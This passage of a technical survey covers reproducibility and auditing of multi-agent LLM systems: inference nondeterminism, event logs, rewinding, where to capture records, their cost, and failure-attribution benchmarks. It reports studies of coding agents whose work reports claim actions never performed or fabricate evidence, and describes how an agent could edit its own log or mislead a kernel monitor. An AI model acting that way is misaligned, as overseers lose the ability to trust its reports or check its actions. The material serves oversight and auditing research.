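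Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this dependence on batch size as the main cause. The lab points out that a server given exactly the same batch returns the same results, which counts against the popular explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. In its experiment, a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

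Small differences like this tend to grow, because the model builds each new token on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon had little in common after the first mismatch. One different token could change an agent's order from 50 to 500, and every later agent would work from the wrong number.

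Besides batch size, reused computation can change a model's answer. To save time, servers often reuse work from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies the differences this causes when each request runs alone, which rules out batching. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter answers, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

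Engineers can remove much of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten programs. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer similar modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* labels its version a beta. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34%.

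Deterministic mode can also slow down responses for users who don't need repeatable answers. In a test by Gond and colleagues, only one of eleven requests in a batch needed a repeatable answer, but switching on SGLang's deterministic mode for it cut the whole batch's output from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size blocks, and discards any that fail. It rechecks only the requests that need repeatable answers.

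Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch with dummy entries up to a constant size. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than one with batch-invariant programs. It guarantees the same answer regardless of what other users are doing, but only with the same model, settings, hardware and software. The retailer could meet these conditions if it ran its own model and preserved the whole set-up. If it rents a model from a provider, fixing the random seed usually can't remove variation that comes from the provider's servers (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

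Hydari and Iqbal also list sources of variation outside the model, such as retrieved documents, the agent's memory, timeouts and live databases. The retailer would have to freeze all of these along with the model to repeat the forecast agent's decision.

Counting how often the model gives each answer may help an investigation more than making its answer perfectly repeatable. The retailer could send the recorded prompt to the same model a hundred times. If 90 of the answers were 500, the fault would probably lie in the report or the prompt. If only two were, e1 was more likely a rare error, and rewording the report might not help much.

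### Changes made outside the log

A fold includes only the events in the log. If the employee in e6 had corrected the pack size directly in the database, bypassing the runtime, the log would still fold to a pack size of 10, while the database would have 12. Even strict replay would succeed, because it compares new events with recorded ones and doesn't check the database. If the retailer then rebuilt the row from its log, it would erase the correction without warning.

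One defence is to stop agents from changing anything directly, as dos Santos Filho does for software projects in *ESAA* (2026). Agents can only propose changes, in a fixed format. A conventional program, the orchestrator, checks each proposal against rules for that type of task, records it in the log, writes the files and updates a project roadmap. A verification command later replays the log, recomputes the roadmap and compares its hash with the stored one.

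The first of two case studies was a simple web page, with nine tasks and 49 events. The second was a dashboard for a medical clinic. Four agents using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked on it for about 15 hours and produced 86 events. They had finished 31 of the 50 tasks when dos Santos Filho analysed the log. Verification passed in both cases, and the orchestrator rejected no proposals.

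The second result is limited because the verification hash covers the task list and project details but not the code. The check would still have passed if someone had changed a source file by hand or an agent had written the wrong code. The full design has an event for each file write, but the clinic project used a shorter list of event types without one. Its entries record, for example, that an agent claimed or completed a task, along with the results of the acceptance checks. The paper argues that a reader can infer the file writes from the claims and completions. These entries may be enough to show that an agent probably wrote something for a task, but not which lines it changed or what those lines contained before.

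To catch changes made outside its log, the retailer would have to compare the folded state with the real database from time to time. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not who changed it or why.

### Rewinding after an order has gone out

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that makes returning to an earlier point in an agent's history an ordinary operation. L3M stores each agent's log in Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. Only one process can write to the log, and it records each model or tool call before starting it, so if the runtime crashes, the next process can find the calls that were still open.

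L3M computes the conversation that the model sees by folding the log. Replay, resuming, rewinding and forking all use the same fold over different prefixes, where a prefix is the log from its start up to some point. To resume after e6, the runtime would fold all six events. To rewind to the moment before e1, it would fold only what came earlier, and a fork from that moment would do the same for a new agent. A rewind adds a record to the end of the log that makes the fold skip the later records. Those records stay in the log, so an investigator can still read them.

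L3M adds short, model-specific notes to each request but doesn't store them in the log. Reproducing a request exactly therefore requires the conversation, those notes, and the version of the software that assembled the request.

Rewinding also restores files. Before one of L3M's file tools changes a file, the runtime saves the old contents in Git. Eisenach and colleagues prove that the restored file matches the original, assuming Git returns what it stored. Rewinding does not undo commands that have already run, web requests, or code the agent has pushed to another server.

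L3M lets agents take some of these irreversible actions without review, as long as a person has limited in advance what those actions can affect. For example, an agent may push code to an approved server. A similar rule could let the purchasing agent order only from approved suppliers, but it would not stop the agent from mistakenly ordering 500 units from one of them.

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. With a general-purpose command shell, it solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. When it had only tools whose effects it could undo or whose reach a person had limited, it solved 27.0%. The difference is a rough estimate of how much performance L3M loses without a shell. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%, but its lead over L3M is harder to interpret because nobody had tuned L3M for performance. The tests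 did not measure how well rewinding repairs the damage from a bad action.

Rewinding could make the damage worse for the retailer. If it rewound its agents to just before e1 and let them continue, the purchasing agent would no longer have a record of its order for 500 units. It might then correctly order 50, and the supplier would ship 550 in total. The last row of Nakajima's table concerns this problem, but its 142,894 failures come from model calls, which Nakajima counts as irreversible because they cost money. The logs contained no purchases or emails, so those actions were not tested.

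A cut in the middle of an order is even harder to handle. If the log contains the purchasing agent's request but not the supplier's reply, the supplier may have accepted the order, refused it or never received it. Nakajima's rules forbid continuing from such a point unless the operator has chosen a way to recover. Some existing tools have weaker safeguards. According to Nakajima, the documentation for LangGraph, a popular agent framework, states that replaying from a saved point runs the later steps again, including calls to outside services. Temporal, a system for running long business processes, instead reuses the recorded results of completed steps. This would prevent a duplicate order during recovery, but it would not stop the delivery of the first 500 units.

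## Where records are captured and what capture costs

Replay, forking and rewinding all work from a record of what the agents did, and software can make that record in several places. The forecast agent's change to the inventory row starts as a model's reply. It passes through the harness and perhaps a gateway, leaves the machine through the operating system and ends in the database. A record made at each point would contain something different:

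| Capture point | What it might record about e1 |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "I updated the reorder quantity from the latest report." |
| The harness | The prompt with the report, the model's reply, and a call to the inventory tool with reorder = 500 |
| A gateway in front of the tools | The forecast agent asked to set reorder to 500, and the gateway allowed it |
| The operating-system kernel | Process 4121 connected to the inventory server and sent 212 bytes |
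| The inventory database's log | The account inventory_svc changed reorder from 0 to 500 |

### The agent's own account

Coding agents usually finish a task with a message about what they did, and developers often rely on it instead of reading the full log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the harness's logs from 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that used only the message to infer which types of action the agent had taken recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Both figures were about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so developers could not use a message's lack of detail to identify sessions that needed correction.

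A summary has to leave things out, but these messages also drifted towards the agent's original plan as its actions departed from it, which is more worrying. The study does not establish how often the messages were false, because the model that judged the harder claims accepted too many of them. In a sample of 99, it accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which agents claimed actions they had not performed or made up evidence. In one of those studies, Hasan and Biswas recommend tying status reports to the commands that ran, the changes in the files and checks on the resulting state. That evidence has to come from outside the agent's own account, because the agent can write anything there.

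### The harness

The harness can log what the model received, what the model returned and what each tool sent back. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, adds every message, tool call and result to an event log. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenHands replaces older events in the model's input with a summary but keeps the originals in the log. It logs the summary too, so an investigator can work out which version the model read at a given step.

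The harness doesn't record what happens inside a tool. If an agent runs a script, the log has the command and the script's printed output, but it may not list the files that the script changed or the servers it contacted. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a logged command also doesn't prove that the program ran. The log can also omit tool calls or include replies that the model never gave, as Dai and colleagues found.

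Whether an agent can alter the harness's log depends on where the log is stored and what permissions the agent has. By default, OpenHands runs the agent and its tools in one process on the local machine and saves events as ordinary files. An agent with a command shell and permission to write to the folder that holds them could in principle edit its own history. Sending each event to another machine as it happens would leave a copy out of the agent's reach.

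### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call, decides whether to allow it, and passes on the calls it allows. The gateway runs outside the harness, so an agent that can edit the harness's files still can't edit the gateway's record. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among three components: the gateway signs a decision to allow or refuse each action, an "effector" carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder adds both steps to a hash chain.

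The main weakness of a gateway is that an action can go around it. Rhodes and Kang address this through control of credentials, the passwords or keys that a system accepts as proof of identity. They prove that every lasting change within the system's declared boundary leaves a record under three conditions:

- Only the effector has credentials that can make such changes.
- The effector waits for a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before it makes each one.
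- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

If the forecast agent still had an old database password in a configuration file, the first condition would fail and the proof would no longer apply. The recorder also signs each change before it takes place, so if the database then rejects the change, the log contains an action that never happened, and an investigator needs the result as well as the request.

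A gateway in front of the tools receives the forecast agent's request but not the report that prompted it. A gateway in front of the model receives the report and the reply, but not the effect of the tool call. The OPAL platform, which runs plant experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, puts its gateway in front of the model. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza et al., 2026) notes that all of the platform's model calls pass through this one gateway, so capturing them doesn't depend on each programmer remembering to add logging. But if the gateway fails, the conversational agent stops working.

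### The operating-system kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs go through it to start other programs, open files and connect to a network, so a tool that monitors the kernel can record what a script did after the harness launched it. On Linux, most recent tools of this kind use eBPF, which attaches small, checked programs to points inside the kernel.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to follow an agent's influence through processes and files. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark to any process the agent starts, any file those processes write and any other process that later reads the file. In a test, an agent's script wrote a file, a second program renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program read it. The agent application's trace ended before the monitoring program read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole path in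 all 30 runs, on two types of processor and with both versions of the tool. If the agents in the AI Village had shared one machine, such a record could have connected the empty contact file to the agent that created it.

Agent-Warden deliberately applies marks broadly. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if the parent never used the child's output. Some activity leaves no mark, such as reading a file through memory mapping. The marks on files disappear when the machine restarts.

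Agent-Warden records nothing about prompts. *AgentSight* (2025) combines kernel events with the model traffic itself. On the agent's machine, it reads outgoing traffic before encryption and incoming traffic after decryption, then matches replies to later actions by timing, process ancestry and content. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each exchange with the model an identifier and attaches it to the processes, files and network connections that follow. The identifier stays on a file after the agent has finished, so a scheduled job that opens the file the next morning can still be traced to the exchange. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often these links are wrong or missing.

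Kernel capture also covers only one machine. Wong and Chen note that when an agent calls a remote tool, local evidence can establish the call and the connection but not what the remote system did. If the retailer's inventory database runs on another server, the kernel on the agent's machine handles only a connection and some encrypted bytes. Kernel capture is therefore more useful for agents that edit files and run programs than for agents that place orders.

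An agent without administrator rights normally can't remove a kernel monitor, but it may be able to mislead one. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can ask to open one file, then swap the name in memory after the monitor has read it but before the kernel acts on it. The study found that 69% of Linux system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, take at least one argument open to such a swap. Monitors that attach deeper in the kernel, after it has made its own copy of the arguments, resist these swaps better.

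### The target system's log

The inventory database can log the change itself, often with the old and new values. Its log also includes changes made outside the agent software, such as the employee's pack-size edit in e6. An agent with permission to update rows but not to administer the database can't alter this log. Of the five records, this log is usually the best evidence that a change took place.

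The database log is poor evidence of why an agent made a change, because the database never receives the report or the model's reply. Many databases also log changes but not reads by default, so the log may not show that the purchasing agent read the figure 500.

It may not identify the agent either. A database can tell who is calling only from the credential that the caller presents. With a shared service account, no later analysis of the database's log alone can separate the agents. The same change would produce one of these two entries:

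```
Shared account:   09:14  inventory_svc    reorder 0 -> 500
Own credential:   09:14  forecast_agent   reorder 0 -> 500
```

An investigator could try to match the shared-account entry to the harness logs by time, but this fails when two agents write at nearly the same moment. Some databases let a program label its connection, for example with an application name. The label helps with debugging, but the program chooses it, so any agent could use another agent's label.

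Giving each agent its own credential solves most of the problem if the agents can't read one another's keys. They might be able to if they all run under one user account on one machine. OpenHands keeps a separate store of secrets for each conversation, gives a secret to a tool only when the tool runs, and masks the value if it appears in the output. A credential for each agent also doesn't distinguish two copies of the forecast agent running at once, so the retailer would need a short-lived credential for each run to tell them apart.

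A gateway can undo this work if it logs in to the database with a single credential, because every change then appears under the gateway's name and the retailer is back to a shared account. Rhodes and Kang's effector would cause the same problem if it used a single login. To avoid this, the gateway can hold a separate credential for each agent and use the matching one, or it can send a request number that the database stores with the change. With a request number, identifying the agent also requires the gateway's log.

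### What capture costs in time

Writing an event log has the lowest measured overhead. Wang and colleagues wrote 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations through OpenHands's normal storage code, and the median write took 0.20 milliseconds. A conversation had 92 events on average, so its writes would take roughly 18 milliseconds, while a single call to a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Recovery after a crash took 7.4 milliseconds for the median conversation. For the longest one, with 358 events, the paper reports under 20 milliseconds in its text but 32.1 in its table. The smaller figure seems to cover only replaying the events, which took 18.9 milliseconds, and not the search for actions that never finished.

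Making the log tamper-evident adds little overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* takes about 48 microseconds to record a typical event with its hash chain and Merkle tree. The paper describes this as the time its system adds, which is true only relative to keeping no log. Plain logging took 20 microseconds in the same test, so the extra protection adds about 27. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event, mostly because the new format has more fields. The slowest 1% of events took 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder builds a tree and signs its root after every hundred events. These tests used artificial events on one computer. A replay of 38 events from real coding runs gave lower times.

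A gateway does more work because it must decide whether each action can go ahead. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, including 1.1 for the decision and 0.8 for the record. They compared runs through the gateway with direct tool calls, 1,000 times for each type of work, on a single machine. A longer list of rules would probably slow the decision.

In real use during a 40-day experiment, OPAL's recording of every agent decision, model exchange, code execution and supercomputer job added less than 1% to total running time. Rosendo and colleagues don't break this figure down or explain how they measured it.

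The overhead of kernel capture varies more. When Cui and colleagues ran a loop of process starts and file reads, writes and renames 1,000 times, Agent-Warden slowed it by 0.2% to 3.5% and increased the processor time spent in the operating system by 0.6% to 3.7%. The 0.2% result, from the faster machine, had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so there may have been no slowdown. Bao and colleagues timed real tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time, and AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5%, although AgentSight's own paper reports under 3%. Each of Bao's results is an average of only five runs, and the number of model calls changes from run to run.

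ExecWeave provides the clearest evidence that capture can slow jobs down considerably. Its portable collector avoids attaching to the kernel so that it can run on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. It repeatedly polls the operating system for current processes and connections, and separately receives notifications when files change. Wong and Chen ran three jobs full of file operations and short programs, each with and without the collector. With it, the shortest job took 408.8% longer, the middle one 85.2% longer and the longest 62.3% longer.

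The collector also missed programs that started and ended between two checks. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 programs that lasted about 16 milliseconds. When it checked every half second, it detected none of those programs and only 13 of 30 that lasted about a quarter of a second.

A missed process can lead to a false accusation. ExecWeave has an optional step that links an agent's command to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. If the real process was missed and a similar one was recorded, ExecWeave can link the command to the wrong process. It labels the link as an inference, and an investigator would have to take that label seriously.

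### Why the percentages don't compare

A percentage depends on the work that recording slows down, and these studies chose very different work:

| System | Work without recording | Added by recording |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Execution | One tool call, 4.1 ms | 2.7 ms, or 65.9% |
| Proof of Execution | Five-step pipeline, 18.4 ms | 2.5 ms, or 13.6% |
| Proof of Execution | Batch of 50 parallel calls, 61.2 ms | 2.7 ms, or 4.4% |
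| Agent-Warden | 1,000 rounds of file and process operations, 1.6 or 8.3 s | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Coding tasks with a live model, 23 to 167 s | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| ExecWeave | File and process jobs, 0.09 to 4.1 s | 62.3% to 408.8% |
| OPAL | Mixed use over 40 days, from under a second to two hours per request | Under 1% |

Rhodes and Kang's gateway adds nearly the same amount of time in all three rows, and the percentage falls only because the work takes longer. None of that work includes waiting for a model. If the purchasing agent spends five seconds on a model call before it places an order, the gateway's 2.7 milliseconds would be about 0.05% of the total. OPAL's percentage is low for a similar reason, since some of its requests waited in a queue for the supercomputer.

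ExecWeave's percentage overhead would probably also fall in a task with long waits, but nobody has measured by how much. Its collector added about 0.4 seconds to the shortest job and 2.6 seconds to the longest, so part of the overhead grows with the job's length. The collector also keeps checking while the agent waits for a model.

The systems don't record the same things either. OpenHands saves the full content of messages and tool results, while Agent-Warden saves links between processes and files, with no prompts. A tool can also do less work by losing events, so a small slowdown means little without a count of the events lost. Houssel and colleagues counted lost events for older kernel tools by running them on jobs with a known number of events, such as 50,000 process starts. Four tools that assemble events into a provenance graph lost 90% to 100% of them in most tests. One of the four,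 CamFlow, slowed the network test by 55% and the file test by 45%, and still lost at least 95% of events in two of its three tests. The only tool that lost nothing was eAudit, which writes a plain stream of events and leaves the graph for later. It slowed the network test by 5.9% and the file test by 12%.

Cui and colleagues checked that Agent-Warden found every link in a small scenario, but they don't report how many events it lost in the 1,000-round loop they used to measure its speed. The retailer would therefore do better to test a tool on its own agents, with a known number of actions, and measure delay and lost events in the same run.

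### Storage for 1,000 agents

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the space that a large fleet would need. If 1,000 agents each complete 20 tasks a day, and each task produces 92 events (the average in the OpenHands test), the fleet completes 20,000 tasks and produces 1.84 million events a day. The estimate treats events from different systems as equivalent, which is only roughly right. Retention rules differ, so the last column assumes that the operator keeps everything for a year.

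| What the operator keeps | Per task | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Execution's compressed events, without tool results or documents | 13 KB | 0.25 GB | 92 GB |
| *Agent Flight Recorder*'s events | 47 KB | 0.94 GB | 340 GB |
| OpenHands's event log, with full content | 380 KB | 7.6 GB | 2.8 TB |
| Every model request in full | 8.7 MB | 175 GB | 64 TB |
| ExecWeave's records of processes, files and connections | 13 MB | 260 GB | 95 TB |

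The OpenHands row uses the median conversation, so it probably understates the total. A few long conversations take up far more space, and 5% of all conversations exceeded 1.4 MB. If every task were that large, the fleet would produce 28 GB a day. Real work may also be longer than the benchmark tasks. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged 61 tool calls. A conversation of 92 events contains at most about 46, because each call produces one event for the action and another for its result. Scaling the row's total by that difference gives about 10 GB a day.

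Content takes up most of the space. Every eight compressed events in the first row take up only 1.1 KB, but Rhodes and Kang expect tool results, retrieved documents and other model inputs to add 10 to 100 times as much. Their system would then need about 3 to 25 GB a day, a range that includes the OpenHands estimate. Leaving out the content saves space, but the retailer would have no copy of the report that the forecast agent misread.

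The fourth row is large because a harness usually resends the whole conversation with each model call. The estimate assumes 46 calls and a conversation that grows steadily to 380 KB, so the average request is 190 KB. An operator that logs model traffic can avoid most of this storage by saving each message once and referring to it by its hash in the logs of later requests.

The last row is calculated as if every task involved as much file activity as ExecWeave's longest test, which produced 12.4 MiB of records in under seven seconds. An agent that mostly places orders would produce far less. For a fleet of coding agents, this volume is a reason to filter events as they are captured. Houssel and colleagues found that attaching a monitor to a single container (an isolated group of processes) added less overhead than recording the whole machine and filtering afterwards. It also halved the number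 of records in a test where a second container was doing the same work.

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a year of OpenHands-style logs would cost about $55 a month, and storing a year of ExecWeave records about $1,900 a month. These amounts exclude backups, search indexes and analysis. *Agent Flight Recorder* also publishes the root of its Merkle tree on a public blockchain after every hundred events, so that outsiders can check the log. At the paper's projected fees, this would cost the fleet about $42 a day on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and about $127,000 a day on Ethereum itself.

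## From a complete record to the agent at fault

Suppose the retailer's record is complete. An investigator can show that the forecast agent wrote the 500, that the purchasing agent read it and ordered 500 units, and that the price cut followed. This doesn't settle which agent caused the failure, because a check by either one would have stopped the order. The forecast agent, which supplied the error, could have reread the report before writing the number, and the purchasing agent, which placed the order, could have noticed that the retailer usually buys about 50 units.

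The answer determines what the retailer changes. If the retailer blames the forecast agent, it might reword that agent's prompt or the report, whereas it might require a person to approve unusually large orders if it blames the purchasing agent. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run.

### Changing one step and running it again

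The usual test is counterfactual: change one step, run everything after it again and see whether the failure disappears. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. They replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones adapt, which gives a new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The error is "decisive" if:

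Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

The retailer has two decisive errors. If the forecast agent writes 50, the purchasing agent orders 50. If the forecast agent still writes 500 but the purchasing agent questions the number, the bad order never goes out. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error, e1.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which places the fault at the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent explicitly assigned to catch an error misses it, that agent is at fault, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the retailer had told the purchasing agent to check quantities, the same events would put the fault at e2. The investigator therefore needs to know each agent's duties as well as its actions.

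Random outputs make the test harder to interpret because a rerun may succeed for reasons unrelated to the change. If the forecast agent misreads the report only twice in a hundred attempts, almost any rerun from before e1 will succeed, even if the investigator's change was irrelevant. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions that earlier work guards against this by rerunning the original action as a placebo and comparing the two results.

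Reruns also diverge quickly from the original run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed one action from runs of a web-browsing agent. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of cases, and it was often in a different part of the website. An investigator can still compare how the runs end, but comparing them step by step is of little use.

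*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how often the failure happens across many reruns instead of relying on one. Each rerun keeps the steps before the suspect step, has the model decide that step again and lets the run continue. But the model then decides every later step again too. Suppose the forecast agent opened the report in one step and wrote the number in the next. Redoing the harmless opening step would also redo the writing step, so opening the report would appear to have caused the failure.

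Shah proposes blaming the latest step at which a fresh decision still measurably changes the outcome. That step is e1 if the purchasing agent always orders whatever quantity the row contains, but e2 if the agent questions unusual figures in four attempts out of ten.

Some failures need two errors at once. Suppose each agent would go wrong on 30% of fresh attempts, and a bad order goes out only if both do:

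| Steps kept as they happened | Chance of a bad order |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Either one alone | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Repeating one agent's step while keeping the other's lowers the chance of a bad order by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, although repeating both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double-counting. It averages what a step adds when the other step is absent and when it is present:

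½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

Each agent's share is 0.455, for a total of 0.91. In an artificial test with the same expected total, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. All of Shah's accuracy tests use artificial cases. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

The one-step test fails in the opposite way when either of two errors is enough to cause the failure. If another agent had independently put 500 in a purchasing plan, correcting only the inventory row would still leave a bad order, and so would correcting only the plan. Neither error would count as decisive. The investigator would have to correct both errors together, and a 40-step run has 780 possible pairs of steps.

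### When the whole context counts as an input

A provenance graph can narrow down which steps to test only if it leaves some links out. A model reads its whole context before each reply, so in principle everything in that context is an input to everything it writes. *CausalFlow* (2026) begins by treating each step as dependent on all the steps before it. On that basis, a run of 92 events, the average in the OpenHands test, would have 4,186 links, and tracing back from the last event would lead to all 91 others.

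This problem is over-connection. In the retailer's case, the graph would implicate every agent and employee who had edited any row the purchasing agent read.

The software behind *CausalFlow* records fewer links. It links each tool result to the call that requested it, and each reasoning step to the previous reasoning step and any observations it refers to. The method then changes individual steps and reruns the task to find which changes turn failure into success.

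A sparser graph is easier to search but can miss a real influence, because text can affect a model's reply even if the model never refers to it. For example, a note about stocking up for the holidays could have made the purchasing agent more likely to accept 500. To test this, the investigator could remove the note, repeat the decision many times and compare the results with those from the original prompt.

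### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to measure whether language models can identify the agent and step at fault from a log. It contains 184 logs of 127 systems failing to answer general questions that required tasks such as searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and each contributed one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

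GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved it to narrow the search. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. On the short logs, GPT-4o picked the right step less often when it read the whole log at once than random guessing would have.

Those results date from May 2025, and newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long Magentic-One logs. The best scores for finding the labelled step were lower, at 52% on the short logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on the long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28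 long logs, in which case a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points.

The same study suggests that some models have more information about the error than their answers include. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. But the classifiers learned from logs with known answers, so they may partly have learned where the experts tended to place the blame.

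A wrong answer can still be useful if it is close. In the original tests, GPT-4o read the whole log and named a step within five of the right one in 43% of the Magentic-One logs. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a smaller model, reports many predictions that missed by more than 30 steps.

Totals over many failures were more reliable. All three of the original approaches correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often. After fifty failed orders, the retailer might learn which agent most needs attention, even if it couldn't trust the verdict on any particular order.

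### Rerunning the task or rebuilding the log

Later methods do more than ask a model to read the log. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, borrow a technique from software testing called spectrum analysis, which looks for code that runs more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Their system, FAMAS, works in three steps:

1. It runs the failed task 20 more times.
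2. A language model converts each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing.
3. A formula scores each action by how closely it goes together with failure.

The core of the formula is:

score = ½ × [a / F + a / (a + b)]

Here F is the number of failed runs, a is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and b is the number of successful runs that contain it. An action that appears in 8 of 9 failed runs and 2 of 12 successful ones scores ½ × (8/9 + 8/10), or about 0.84. FAMAS then adjusts the score for repeated actions and for how active each agent is.

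FAMAS found the right agent in 58% of all Who&When logs and the right step in 29%. Its step accuracy was highest on the Magentic-One logs, at 41%, probably because longer runs provide more behaviour to compare. It took an average of 105 minutes per failure, and about four hours for a Magentic-One log.

The method finds correlations, so in the retailer's case it could fail to separate the source of the error from its consequence. If the purchasing agent always follows the inventory row, "forecast agent writes 500" and "purchasing agent orders 500" appear in exactly the same runs, and the core formula gives both the maximum score of 1. The method could also miss a rare error. If the forecast agent misreads the report only 2% of the time, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 20 new runs repeats the mistake.

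*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate causes from symptoms with a causal graph. The method links steps by the data that passes between them, reverses the links, and ranks the suspects using Shapley values and simulated corrections. The paper's explanation for reversing the links is confusing, because in its example bad data from one agent makes a later agent fail, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. Reversed links do help an investigator trace back from a symptom, and step accuracy on the short logs fell by 8 points without them.

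The method found the right step in 36% of the short logs and 18% of the Magentic-One logs. These figures are rough because the researchers used 80% of Who&When for training and 10% for tuning, which left about 18 logs for the test. In a separate, more encouraging experiment, another model used the diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs, and the success rate rose from 15% to 38%, compared with 18% for random repairs.

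*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a method that needs no reruns. A language model divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced. It links these entries, then writes a standard for what success would have looked like in each subtask. CHIEF works backwards from the end to find the subtasks that did not meet their standard, and then the agents and steps responsible.

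For each suspect step, CHIEF checks whether the error was already present in the input. The purchasing agent received 500 and ordered 500, so the search would continue upstream. The forecast agent received a sound report and wrote the wrong number, so the search would stop at e1. CHIEF also clears a step if a later step corrected its error. For all of these checks, CHIEF relies on a model's judgement about what would have happened and never tests that judgement by running the agents.

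On the Magentic-One logs, adding only the graph to a plain prompt raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph's dense structure overwhelmed the model, as one would expect from over-connection. The full method, which also includes standards and checks, reached 29% step accuracy and 78% agent accuracy.

The main results on Who&When are:

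| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 54% | 13% | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35% | 26% | 34% | 7% |
| Causal inference | 49% | 36% | 57% | 18% |
| FAMAS | 56% | 24% | 62% | 41% |
| CHIEF | 77% | 52% | 78% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

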